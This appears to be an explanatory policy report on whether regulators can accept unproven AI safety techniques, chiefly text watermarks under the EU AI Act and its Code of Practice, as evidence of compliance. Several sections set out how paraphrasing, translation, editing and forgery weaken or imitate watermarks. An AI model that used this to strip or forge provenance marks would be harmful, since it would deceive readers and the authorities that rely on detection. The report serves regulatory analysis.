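# How regulators should treat unproven AI safety techniques offered as evidence of compliance

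## When does a law depend on a technique that has not been shown to work?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often require a result that only software can deliver. A company may have to make machine-written text recognisable, take one person's data out of a trained model, or stop a model from helping with a dangerous task. The company then points to a technical measure as evidence that it has done so. *Compliance evidence* is whatever a company shows a regulator to establish that it has met a legal duty or a commitment. Many of the measures companies now offer as compliance evidence are new, and researchers have not yet established how well they work in the conditions relevant to the law. Regulators still have to decide how far to accept them.

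Text watermarking is a current example. A *watermark* is a pattern in AI output that software can detect but people do not notice. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. On 14 August, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply. If a regulator asks Anthropic how it meets this duty and the company replies that its output carries a watermark, the regulator must decide how far that reply shows compliance.

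A language model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) from several candidates, and a random number normally decides between candidates that would do equally well. Anthropic instead derives that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Anyone who holds the key can later check whether a passage fits the choices the key would have produced, and estimate the probability that Claude was involved in writing it.

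### Four links between the claim and the goal

Four things have to be true before the company's reply amounts to what the legislators wanted:

1. The method works in tests.
2. The company's own system uses the method properly.
3. The method holds up in real conditions, including against people who try to defeat it.
4. The public harm that led to the law falls.

People can easily mistake evidence of one of these for evidence of the next, because a single sentence about a watermark seems to cover all four.

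There is public evidence for the first link. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024 and later released as open-source code. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran that code on two models whose weights anyone can download. For the same 500 prompts, they generated answers with the watermark, answers without it, and, as a control, a second set of unmarked answers from a different random seed. The watermark altered the prose no more than changing the seed did, and the detector found the watermark more often in longer passages.

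These results are *method evidence*, meaning test results for a published method in general. *Deployment evidence* is results for the particular system a company runs. Outsiders have very little of it for Claude. They cannot see how strongly Anthropic applies the mark, whether and when it switches the mark off because the next word is too predictable, or how it has set its detector. Nemecek and colleagues trace much of the public dispute over Claude's watermark to people who treated evidence about the method as proof about the product, or evidence about the product as proof about the method.

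Both sides in the dispute over Anthropic's watermarking relied at least partly on evidence from other systems. Anthropic supports its claim that watermarking does not reduce quality partly with internal tests, which outsiders cannot repeat, and partly with a Google DeepMind comparison. Google gave watermarked text to some users of its own model, Gemini, and found no significant difference in their ratings. Gemini is a different product, and Google ran the comparison itself and reported only totals. The comparison also measured whether users liked the answers, which does not show whether a detector would recognise them. Critics objected that watermarking would spoil computer code, relying in effect on a finding about watermarks that shift the model's word probabilities. Anthropic reports using a kind that changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words.

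Perhaps the most useful public fact about the second link comes from a footnote on Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anthropic states there that the output of six older models "may not reliably carry the text watermark" when a customer changes the settings that control how the model samples words. Testing the published method could not have revealed this. Outsiders can check one of Anthropic's assurances on Claude itself, that the watermark adds no hidden characters, and their inspections have so far supported it.

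The third link concerns *robustness*, which is how well a technique keeps working under ordinary changes and deliberate attempts to defeat it. A claim of robustness means little without a list of those changes. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) frames the practical question as which evidence survives which transformations, and at what error rates. Anthropic expects some of its watermark to survive light editing, but acknowledges that heavy editing, paraphrase or translation may leave nothing to detect, and that very short passages may carry too little signal. A company that had tested only light edits could truthfully report that its watermark survives editing.

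Voluntary commitments can also depend on techniques that have not been shown to work. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on marking AI-generated content agree to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. In a simulation, Delbianco and colleagues found that text of about that length may be too short for a detector to reach a firm verdict after ordinary editing. A signatory can therefore meet its commitment by watermarking text that its detector may not reliably identify once edited.

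Even a watermark that survives may not reduce the harm the law is meant to address. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists among the risks behind the Code that AI-generated content will deceive people or erode trust in public information. Claude's watermark shows that Claude probably chose some of the words, but not whether they are true or who takes responsibility for them. Axios pointed out, in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), that a communications team using Claude to tidy or translate a human-written press release could cause it to be marked as AI-generated. By Anthropic's account, light proofreading often leaves too few of Claude's words for a detector to register, while a translation carries the mark throughout. A fabricated news story that has gone through a paraphrasing tool may carry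 no mark. Most readers cannot check either text, because by early December 2026 Anthropic had opened its detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers.

*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) concludes that purely technical means cannot stop the spread of malicious AI content. To show that the fourth link holds, someone would have to measure deception itself rather than a detection rate.

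### Deletion, unlearning and anonymisation

The same chain applies to techniques that companies use to protect personal data. *Deletion* removes data from the places where a company stores it, such as a customer database and its backups. An inspector with access can check whether the record is gone. But if the company trained a model on the record, erasing the file does not undo the changes that training made to the model's internal numbers.

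*Machine unlearning* is meant to remove the influence that deleted data still has on a trained model, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. *Exact unlearning* retrains the model without the data. *Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing model and aims for a similar result, usually with much less computation. A company that deletes a customer's file and then tells the authority that the customer's data is gone has good evidence that this is true of its database, but no evidence that it is true of its model.

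*Anonymisation* alters data so that nobody can identify the people it describes by any means reasonably likely to be used. Whether a data set meets that standard depends on what other people can do, so it may meet it one year and fail it a few years later, when someone publishes another data set that can be matched against it.

### How a rule takes in a technique

The wording of a rule determines how much a company has to prove. If the rule names a method, the company only has to show that it used that method. Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires service providers to write identifying information into a file's metadata, the description in the file's header, but only encourages digital watermarks. An official of the agency said the design reflects what most platforms can manage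 and afford, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. An inspector can check compliance with such a rule in minutes, but the provider has still complied even if someone takes a screenshot, which removes the metadata.

A useless measure can even satisfy a rule of this kind. Fábrega and colleagues studied 43 legislative documents, all but one of them American, and found that fourteen required some form of imperceptible mark. Only two of those mentioned a process for detecting it. The researchers note that a mark nobody can detect could in principle satisfy the literal wording of a bill that leaves detection out.

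Legislators can also demand a quality and then soften the demand, as the EU did. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, marking solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for cost and for the generally acknowledged state of the art. *Technically feasible* limits the duty to what available technology can do. *State of the art*, in EU law, means the developed and accepted level of technical practice at a given time, which need not include experimental research. California's SB 942 similarly requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". Fábrega and colleagues object that this sets a moving target, since expectations shift whenever the technology improves. It can also reduce what the law requires when a technique is weak,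 so if no robust text watermark exists, a fragile one may be enough to comply.

India's amended rules call for permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, but only where technically feasible, according to Bar & Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content*.

Companies get firmer protection from a *safe harbour*, a rule under which anyone who takes a listed step counts as compliant, or from a *rebuttable presumption*, which treats a party as compliant until someone shows otherwise. The AI Act contains such a presumption in *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which treats high-risk AI systems as meeting the Act's requirements where they follow harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities,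 which must then show that a system does not conform. To do so, they need evidence from deployment, which often only the company holds.

Finally, a company's voluntary promise can become a standard in practice. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and Delbianco and colleagues stress that following it is neither conclusive evidence of compliance nor grounds for presuming it. But the European Commission, on its page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, tells signatories that they may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and tells everyone else to find adequate alternatives and expect more requests for information. About 190 organisations had signed by the time the duty took effect. The promise is also narrower than the law, since the Commission's guidelines treat a watermark as one of several possible marking techniques, while the comparison in Orrick's *EU AI Act*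 (2026) lists it as mandatory under the Code.

### What makes a technique immature

An *immature technique* is one whose performance nobody has yet established with repeatable tests under the conditions that matter to the rule. To identify one, it helps to ask whether there is an agreed test, whether outsiders have repeated the results, and whether anyone has tried the method against an opponent who adapts.

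Benchmarks for text watermarking use different passage lengths and different attacks, and they report detection at different false-positive rates (the share of unmarked texts that a detector wrongly flags as marked). As Nemecek and colleagues observe, the same product could pass one benchmark and fail another. Outsiders have tested the published method, but they cannot run the same comparison on Claude or Gemini. Researchers have also tested watermarking against attackers who adapt to the watermark, and the attackers do well. Paraphrasing with a second model weakens the mark considerably, and a mathematical result rules out, under stated assumptions, any watermark that both preserves text quality and resists every efficient attacker.

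Maturity therefore differs from strength, since researchers may understand a method thoroughly and know it to be weak. A regulator who knows what defeats a technique is better placed than one who has only an untested promise that nothing will. The technique also has to be tested under the conditions the law covers. Nemecek and colleagues found that detection on computer code was close to chance, and they count this against providers because they take the marking duty to cover code. The European Commission says the duty does not cover source code. If the Commission's reading stands, the result does not affect compliance with Article 50(2), though it matters for other purposes.

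Two other failures can look like immaturity to a regulator. A company may apply a mature technique badly, for example by encrypting customer records with a well-tested cipher and storing the key beside them. The company then has to repair its set-up. Or the company's claim may be false, for example if it says all its text carries a watermark but has quietly turned the watermark off for some customers. With an immature technique, a company can do everything properly, tell the truth, and still fail to deliver the result. Rules can provide for that case with a *fallback duty*, which sets out what a company must do if the accepted technique turns out not to work, and a *review trigger*, an event or date that requires the regulator to reconsider whether to accept the technique.

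Telling these cases apart usually takes access to the company's systems. Anthropic says that nobody can trace its watermark to a particular user or organisation, and the published method embeds no identifying information. But a company that gave each customer a separate key could identify the source of a text by checking which key matches the text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no external test can distinguish that arrangement from a single shared key. Anthropic's assurance may well be true, but a regulator who wants to confirm it has to inspect how the company assigns and stores its keys.

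## What do laws on marking AI-generated content require of watermarks?

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce in a format that software can read, and to make sure that people can detect the mark. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that does only one of these has not complied. A mark that nobody can detect therefore fails the EU requirement, although it could satisfy the literal wording of many American bills.

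Companies have to read the Act together with two other documents. The European Commission's guidelines, dated 20 July 2026, set out how it interprets the Act. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, is a set of commitments that companies can choose to sign. Six independent experts led the drafting, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, organised the process.

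The duty to mark AI-generated content began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the EU market before that day had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). If Anthropic still offers the six older Claude models whose text may not reliably carry its watermark, the duty now covers systems built on those models too. Companies do not have to mark anything their systems produced before August. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; for small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower.

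### The four requirements

A company's marking and detection tools must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The European Commission defines the terms as follows:

- *Reliable* tools accurately tell a system's output from other content under normal conditions, across the variety of content the system produces.
- *Robust* tools still do so under varying conditions, "covering both common alterations and adversarial attacks".
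- *Interoperable* tools work together across companies, so that people can detect AI content whichever marking technique its provider used.
- *Effective* tools detect the company's marks and enable people to distinguish its AI output from other content.

Robustness is the hardest of these requirements to meet for text, because paraphrasing weakens watermarks so much. The definition of robustness covers deliberate attacks, so a watermark that survives only a spelling correction falls well short of it.

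None of the four terms refers to the quality of the marked output, but quality was central to the August 2026 dispute over Claude's watermark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) covered the dispute.

Before the final guidelines and Code appeared, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, objected that the Act gives no operational definition of any of the four terms, so a provider could not work out whether a particular watermark was effective enough or how to measure its robustness under realistic processing. The guidelines answer part of this objection by settling, for example, that robustness covers deliberate attacks and that reliability concerns unaltered content. But they give no error rate and no test, so a company cannot tell from the definitions alone whether a detector that finds 60% of marked passages would pass, or even one that finds 99%.

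Another objection from Schmitt and colleagues is now much weaker. They read Article 50(2) as requiring a mark that people can perceive as well as one that machines can read. They argued that this would be especially awkward for synthetic training data, since a model trained on marked examples may learn the mark as if it were part of the content. The Commission reads the duty as covering only machine-readable marks, with visible labels optional. It also excludes content that passes between machines without any human seeing it, which would exempt some synthetic training data. A model could still learn machine-readable marks from synthetic data that isn't exempt.

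### What "technically feasible" means

All four requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible. Schmitt and colleagues also asked who decides what is feasible, by what standard, and at what point in a system's life.

The European Commission treats a solution as feasible if a company can implement it with available technology, methods and engineering practices, within the architecture and operating environment concerned. Companies do not have to use something that nobody has yet developed or put on the market. The test is objective and does not depend on an individual provider's resources, so a start-up cannot argue that marking is infeasible because it has no engineer who knows how to do it.

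Cost is a separate consideration, which the Commission ties mainly to the kind of output. A car's built-in navigation system can rely on metadata alone if its output cannot leave the vehicle. Strictly technical material that stays among a fixed group of professionals inside the companies concerned may need no mark.

The state of the art rests on consolidated findings and need not include experimental research, so a provider is not in breach merely because it has not adopted a promising watermark from a recent paper. But providers must keep adapting their marking and detection tools, in a timely and proportionate way, as the state of the art changes.

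National market surveillance authorities decide whether a system complies in most cases, but the AI Office decides where a company builds the system on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore supervise Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. It also organised the drafting of the Code, and the Code's drafters expect it to endorse the future benchmarks for testing marks. If it does, the same office will have been involved in the commitments, the tests and the enforcement for the most widely used systems.

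### How the Code turns the requirements into measures

The Code acknowledges that in most cases no single marking technique meets all four requirements, so companies that sign it must use at least two layers of marking for audio, images, video and "containerised" text (text inside a file such as a PDF or Word document).

One layer is digitally signed metadata, which records whether the content is AI-generated and shows whether anyone has tampered with that record. The Code doesn't name a standard for this metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, thinks only C2PA fits the description. C2PA is an open standard from a coalition that Adobe founded. The other layer is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. An image watermark may survive a screenshot, which discards metadata, but metadata can hold far more information. Authorities are to judge the layers together, so neither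 has to meet all four requirements alone.

Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, has no place for metadata, so the Code accepts a single layer of marking, the watermark, and requires it only for text longer than 200 tokens. According to the glossary, current techniques reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and the drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

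The drafters accept that a watermark in a text of this length may be less reliable than one in a very long text, so they let companies restrict the detector to verified experts, such as authorities, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The restriction reduces the chance that, say, a teacher will accuse a student based on a weak result, but it doesn't improve the detector. It also prevents most readers of AI-written text from checking it, although the guidelines say that people who may be exposed to content should have the means to detect its origin. The restriction must end once better detectors become the state of the art.

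The Code therefore requires the least for free-form text, where watermarking is weakest. The drafters concluded that one technique was not enough for images and required a second, but they accepted one for text because they had no second technique of the same kind to require. That may be a fair reading of "technically feasible", but a company that points to the Code's acceptance of a single layer has not shown that a text watermark alone is robust or reliable.

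The drafters were stricter about other techniques. They judged *forensic detection*, which looks for traces of AI generation in unmarked content, not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Companies may offer it as an extra and may limit the results to experts. *Fingerprinting* stores a condensed description of each output so that someone can look it up later, and *logging* stores the output itself. Neither is sufficient on its own. The Code does not explain which criterion text watermarking met and forensic detection did not.

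#### Testing and error rates

The Code lists the ordinary changes that marks should withstand. For text, these include swapping words, substituting look-alike letters from other alphabets, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. For images, they include compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. This improves on the Act, because a company can no longer call its watermark robust without considering which changes it has tested.

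The wording on deliberate attacks is weaker. Signatories must ensure that their tools are robust to typical processing, to the extent technically feasible, but for malicious behaviour the detailed commitment is to ensure that robustness "is assessed". Each company chooses which attacks are plausible enough to test, then measures whether its tools can verify a mark's integrity, meaning whether someone has altered the mark to misrepresent where the content came from. This suits forged or damaged marks better than erased ones, because there may be nothing left to verify if an attacker has paraphrased a text until no watermark remains.

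Signatories must also demonstrate "low error rates" on both their own marked output and other content, across different lengths and subjects. The Code sets no maximum error rate and no numerical measure of effectiveness, which depends on whether people can access and understand the detection results.

Companies must test before release and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they use internal benchmarks and industry best practice, and may bring in independent experts. These tests should produce much of the deployment evidence that outsiders currently lack. The Code contains no clear commitment to publish it, but authorities can request a company's compliance documentation and access to its marking and detection tools.

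#### Interoperability and review

A watermark detector generally recognises only the marks it was built for. Someone with a text of unknown origin would have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one way round this:

- a standard access method that sends a query to the relevant companies' detectors
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that identifies which detector to use
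- a shared detection service that any signatory can join
- another solution that works comparably well

The AI Office will review the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* at least every two years, according to the Code's question-and-answer page. It may also update the Code in response to new technology or experience. Some commitments should become stricter before a review, because companies must keep testing against the evolving state of the art. But the review arrangements would not oblige the AI Office to reopen the Code early if researchers broke a widely used watermark.

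### What a company gains by signing

On 8 July 2026 the Commission concluded that the Code adequately covers the marking and labelling duties, and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, endorsed this conclusion the next day (law firm Morais Leitão, *Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Companies had signed on condition of a positive assessment. The Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the assessment establishes whether following the Code adequately ensures compliance and whether companies can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Without the assessment, following the Code would carry less legal value.

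The assessment came 25 days before the duty began, so the Commission could judge the commitments as written, and perhaps the techniques based on what it already knew, but not how well signatories would carry out their commitments.

Companies that sign the Code face fewer requests for information. Under the European Commission's guidelines, authorities will also focus their supervision of signatories on whether they have followed the Code and implemented its measures. If an authority fines a signatory, it may count the commitments the company has implemented as a mitigating factor.

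The European Commission expects companies that do not sign the Code to explain their own measures, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures, so the Code serves as a benchmark even for them. The Commission warns on its page about the Code that these companies also face less certainty, because different national authorities will assess their measures case by case.

The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They had to accept the section as a whole. Any signatory can withdraw, but it then loses the benefits.

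### Can checking adherence replace checking the result?

Supervision through the Code has practical advantages. EU authorities have no agreed benchmark for watermarks, and if each invented its own, the same product could pass in one country and fail in another. Checking a list of measures is also cheaper and more predictable. The list includes performance, so a signatory that has tested nothing, or whose tests show high error rates, has not followed the Code.

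An authority could find a company compliant without testing how well its watermark works. Suppose it inspects a company that runs a chatbot. The chatbot's longer answers carry a watermark, fact-checkers can use the company's detector, and the company's files contain test reports with error rates it describes as low. An inspector could reasonably tick every item. To check how well the watermark works, the inspector would have to collect a few thousand marked and human-written passages, edit them as users do, run the detector and count the mistakes. Even then, the Code sets no number of mistakes at which the company fails.

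For some commitments, checking that a company has adhered to them is almost the same as checking the result. If an image file contains valid signed metadata, the company has done what the measure requires, and anyone with suitable software can confirm it. For a watermark's reliability and robustness, checking adherence mostly shows that the company has a process until someone independent has set the test and the pass mark. Only then can it replace checking the result.

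The guidelines also direct closer examination at the wrong companies, or at least not the most important ones. They say non-signatories may receive more requests for access so that authorities can assess how effective, interoperable, robust and reliable their tools are, but several of the largest producers of AI text have signed. Authorities can still test a signatory's watermark just as thoroughly, because signatories have promised access on a reasoned request and the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Whether authorities use that power will matter more for text than anything else in the Code.

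### California, China and the White House commitments

Other marking rules ask for less from text watermarks, or do not ask for them at all.

| Rule | Content covered | Strength of the hidden mark | Detection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Audio, images, video, text | Effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible | Provider must make it available | Applied from 2 August 2026, and from 2 December to older systems |
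| California, SB 942 as amended | Audio, images, video | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible | Provider must offer a free public tool | Start date of 2 August 2026 |
| China, labelling measures | Text, audio, images, video, virtual scenes | Metadata required, watermarks encouraged | Platforms must check metadata | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| White House commitments of 2023 | Audio and visual content | "Robust", with no definition | Companies promised to develop tools | Voluntary |

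California enacted SB 942, its AI Transparency Act, in 2024. An amendment signed in October 2025, AB 853, moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. The law applies to providers with more than a million monthly users, and Fábrega and colleagues put the penalty at $5,000 per violation. Its standard for hidden marks sounds stricter than the EU's, but the same qualifier softens it. The law also excludes text, which is the hardest case.

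From 2027, AB 853 also requires large online platforms, among other things, to show users the provenance data that comes with content and not to strip it out, which is a common way for marks to disappear. Under Article 50, the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks.

China's measures place more duties on platforms. A platform that finds an AI label in a file's metadata must tell its users that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no such label, it labels the content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares that AI was involved, and as suspected AI-generated when it detects other traces of AI. A file without a metadata label is therefore not automatically treated as human work. The measures also require visible labels, including on text, though anyone who copies an AI-written paragraph can leave out the label.

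In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with the White House to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for audio and visual content, but not for text. The commitments carried no penalties of their own, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. An executive order of October 2023, since revoked, directed federal agencies to identify standards and methods for labelling and detecting AI content. Five of the seven companies have now signed the provider section of the EU Code, which commits them to considerably more.

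### Where legislation departs from what the technology can do

A study of 43 legislative documents by Fábrega and colleagues shows how common these drafting problems are. The documents were published between January 2022 and 3 January 2025, and two of the researchers coded each one's scope, duties, technical requirements and penalties. Only seven were enacted, and most of the others lapsed when a legislative session ended, so the study is better evidence of what legislators proposed than of what companies must now do. The AI Act is the only EU law in the set, and the study does not cover the later guidelines and Code.

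All fourteen documents that require AI providers to mark content are worded as if every output could carry a mark. But a text watermark needs some choice of words, and some answers allow none, such as a single vowel or the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick*. Researchers therefore define watermarking schemes as working only under certain conditions. EU officials have since moved towards this approach. The guidelines exclude single words and captions, and the Code exempts text under 200 tokens.

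Legislators also required marks to hold more information than some can. Eight documents require details of the AI model or tool, and four require information about the content's creation, such as the date and time, but text watermarks can typically hold only a few bits. This is a sound objection to such rules for text, though it matters less in California, where the disclosure duty does not cover text. Information about who created something, and when, can also endanger the creator's privacy. Signatories to the EU Code must record in the metadata whether AI generated or manipulated the content, sign that record digitally and, where the system has time information, time-stamp it. They may also name the AI system, its provider or the model, but don't have to.

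Seven documents prohibit removing marks. Compressing an image or tidying the spaces in a text can remove a watermark by accident, and researchers have to remove watermarks to test their strength. Only a bill in Ohio limited the offence to people who meant to hide that the content was AI-generated. Under the narrower EU Code, signatories prohibit intentional tampering with metadata in their terms of use, except for purposes such as security audits and research, and promise not to offer tools for circumventing their own marks.

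Ten documents mention robustness, always in general terms. Fábrega and colleagues point out that such general wording gives developers no basis for choosing between designs, because an image watermark that survives cropping may not survive compression, and vice versa. They found little in the documents about other technical properties, including false positives. A law that requires the strongest possible mark without addressing false positives could push companies towards detectors that flag human work. The Code's list of alterations and its requirement to measure error rates address this gap, but the Code sets no thresholds.

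Forgery receives even less attention. An attacker with enough marked examples can learn to imitate most watermarks and could then, for example, put a company's watermark on an offensive image and blame the company for it. A watermark may therefore help a reader guess where an image came from but be too weak to prove it in a dispute. Signatories to the Code have to consider copying attacks if they regard them as a plausible threat.

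The hardest part of enforcement is establishing a violation. No method can identify unmarked AI content with certainty, which is one reason to require marks. If an authority finds a suspicious article with no watermark, a person may have written it, a provider may have failed to mark it, or someone may have removed the mark. The authority can rarely tell which from the article alone. To find out whether a provider complies, the authority has to generate new output from the provider's system and check that output for a watermark.

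## How well do watermarks perform when tested?

An authority that generates fresh text from a provider's system and runs the detector on it may find no watermark in many passages, even if the provider has done everything properly. A text watermark is a faint statistical signal, and short or predictable passages carry little of it. The best-documented example is SynthID-Text, the method behind the watermarks in Gemini and Claude. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

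### How the signal gets into the text

SynthID-Text leaves the model alone and changes only how software draws the next token from the model's probabilities:

1. Software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens (four of them in Google DeepMind's experiments) to produce a seed, a number that looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The seed determines a series of scores, each 0 or 1, for every token the model might choose.
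3. The software draws a set of candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times.
4. The candidates meet in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The higher score wins each match, and chance settles ties. Each round uses a new score, and the winner of the final becomes the next token.

A tournament of three rounds starts with eight candidates. Google DeepMind generally used 30 rounds.

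To check a passage, the detector needs the key but not the model. It recalculates each token's scores and averages them. About half the scores are 1 in ordinary text, and the average is slightly higher in marked text because high-scoring tokens were more likely to be chosen.

The chosen token is more likely to score 1 when the model had more choice. For a single round, Delbianco and colleagues give the chance as ½ + (1 − C)/4, where C is the probability that two independent draws from the model produce the same token. If the model is certain of the next token, C is 1 and the chance stays at 50%, so that token carries no signal. With two equally likely tokens, the chance is 62.5%, and with four it is about 69%.

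Each token adds little evidence, so the detector needs many of them. *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (Every, 2026) gives a made-up example of a paragraph with eight places where another word would have worked as well. Seven of the eight words match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in the unmarked one. If each word had an even chance of matching, an unmarked paragraph would have seven or more matches about 3.5% of the time. A detector meant to flag no more than 1% of unmarked texts therefore could not flag a paragraph with seven matches out of eight, but seventy out of eighty would be close to conclusive.

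*TextSeal* (2026) shows mathematically that a different text watermark also depends on how much choice the model has over the next word, as Google DeepMind's does. This dependence means that a watermark can weaken when the model changes, even if the watermarking method stays the same. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to predict the next word with more certainty, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. A company that tested its watermark on last year's model therefore has limited evidence about how well it works on this year's.

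Providers can strengthen the watermark, but with some loss of text quality. The tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average when each match has two candidates. Adding more candidates strengthens the signal but moves the wording away from what the model would otherwise have produced. The added computation is hardly an obstacle, since 30 rounds slowed one of Google's models by 0.57%.

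### How often the detector finds the mark

Nemecek and colleagues also measured detection in their September 2026 study, which found no measurable harm to prose. They used two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to respond to the 500 prose prompts and 364 programming problems, with ten answers per problem. At each passage length, they set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked outputs, then counted how many marked outputs it flagged.

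| Marked output | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, 200 tokens: share detected | 39% | 39% |
| Prose, 400 tokens: share detected | 59% | 56% |
| Prose, full length: separation from unmarked text (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Code, full length: separation from unmarked code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Watermarks did badly on code because programs leave the model few free choices and most of the answers were short. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Paragraph 68 of the European Commission's guidelines excludes source code from the marking duty, so only the prose figures matter for compliance.

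The prose figures come from one watermark configuration and one detector, so 39% should not be quoted as the detection rate for Claude or Gemini. The researchers used the setting that preserves the model's probabilities and a detector that takes a plain average. Google also distributes a trained detector, and Dathathri and colleagues found that some other scoring methods improve detection. A provider with a stronger watermark or a better detector could detect well over 39% of marked text, while one with a more predictable model could detect less. The 1% false-positive rate comes from unmarked AI output, and the researchers did not measure how often the detector flags human writing.

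They also tested only English. Google DeepMind reports that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations of watermarking in 11 languages that found both quality and detectability uneven. An authority in Estonia, for example, would want results in Estonian before accepting a provider's English ones.

### What a flag is worth

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds as if 99 flags in 100 are right. How many are right depends on how common marked text is among the texts people check. Suppose someone runs the detector on 10,000 texts of 200 tokens each, with the detection rate from the study:

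| | 5% of texts carry the mark | 20% of texts carry the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts | 500 | 2,000 |
| Marked texts flagged | 195 | 780 |
| Marked texts missed | 305 | 1,220 |
| Unmarked texts flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 91% |

With the same detector and settings, one flag in three is wrong in the first case and about one in eleven in the second. A teacher whose students rarely use AI should therefore trust a flag less than a teacher whose students often do. In both cases the detector misses 61% of marked texts. A clean result is also weak evidence that a text is unmarked. When 20% of all texts carry the mark, about 13% of those that pass as clean carry it too.

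Flags are more reliable on longer texts. At 400 tokens, with 5% of texts marked, about three in four flags are correct. A stricter threshold would also reduce false flags, but the detector would miss more marked texts. At any fixed false-flag rate, the number of wrong flags grows with the number of unmarked texts checked, so a 1% rate produces 10,000 wrong flags in a million unmarked texts. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI in 2024 gave this problem as one reason for not releasing a text watermark it had already built.

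Some detectors can also return an inconclusive result. Google's public version labels text "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain", and Dathathri and colleagues show that abstaining on doubtful texts can keep the detection rate at 95% and the false positive rate at 1% for the remaining texts. This design is sensible for users, but a company could truthfully report those two figures to a regulator even if its detector returned "uncertain" for most short passages. Companies should therefore report the share of texts rated "uncertain" alongside the error rates.

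None of these numbers covers text that a person wrote and a model then edited, which is probably a large part of what people will want to check. Such text is partly watermarked, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for it.

### What editing does to the signal

Rewriting or translating a text weakens the watermark signal. Dathathri and colleagues list this among their method's limitations, but note that a paraphrase usually changes the text significantly. Even modest editing weakens the signal, because each token's scores depend on the tokens before it, so changing one word disrupts the evidence from several tokens.

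Delbianco and colleagues calculated how much editing weakens a watermark in the simplest case, random word substitutions with a four-token seed. If an editor changes 10% of the words, about 59% of the average signal remains. Because the detector cannot identify which tokens still carry signal, it has to average over all of them and needs nearly three times as much text to reach the same confidence. A company that assumes the detector can pick out the intact passages will overstate how much editing its watermark tolerates. In the study's simulation, this assumption overstated the limit roughly twofold. At about 4,000 tokens, it put the limit at 36% of words changed, when the true limit was 20%.

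They also simulated texts of 200 tokens, the length at which the EU's Code begins to require a watermark. After 10% of the words were changed, their detector confirmed the watermark in 24% of marked texts and gave an inconclusive result for two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed the watermark in 90% of marked texts.

Another of their results matters more for how regulators should read a company's test report. They set the detector's thresholds on unedited text and then ran it on watermarked texts in which 15% of the words had changed. The share of these texts that it wrongly reported as lacking support for a watermark rose from about 10% to between 80% and nearly 100%. When they set the thresholds on similarly edited text, the error stayed near 10% and the detector gave more inconclusive answers instead. The simulation used a single tournament round and artificial text, so the percentages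 do not carry over to Claude, but a detector for Claude's watermark would face the same danger if it were calibrated on unedited output and then applied to text found online.

### Why no watermark can resist every attack

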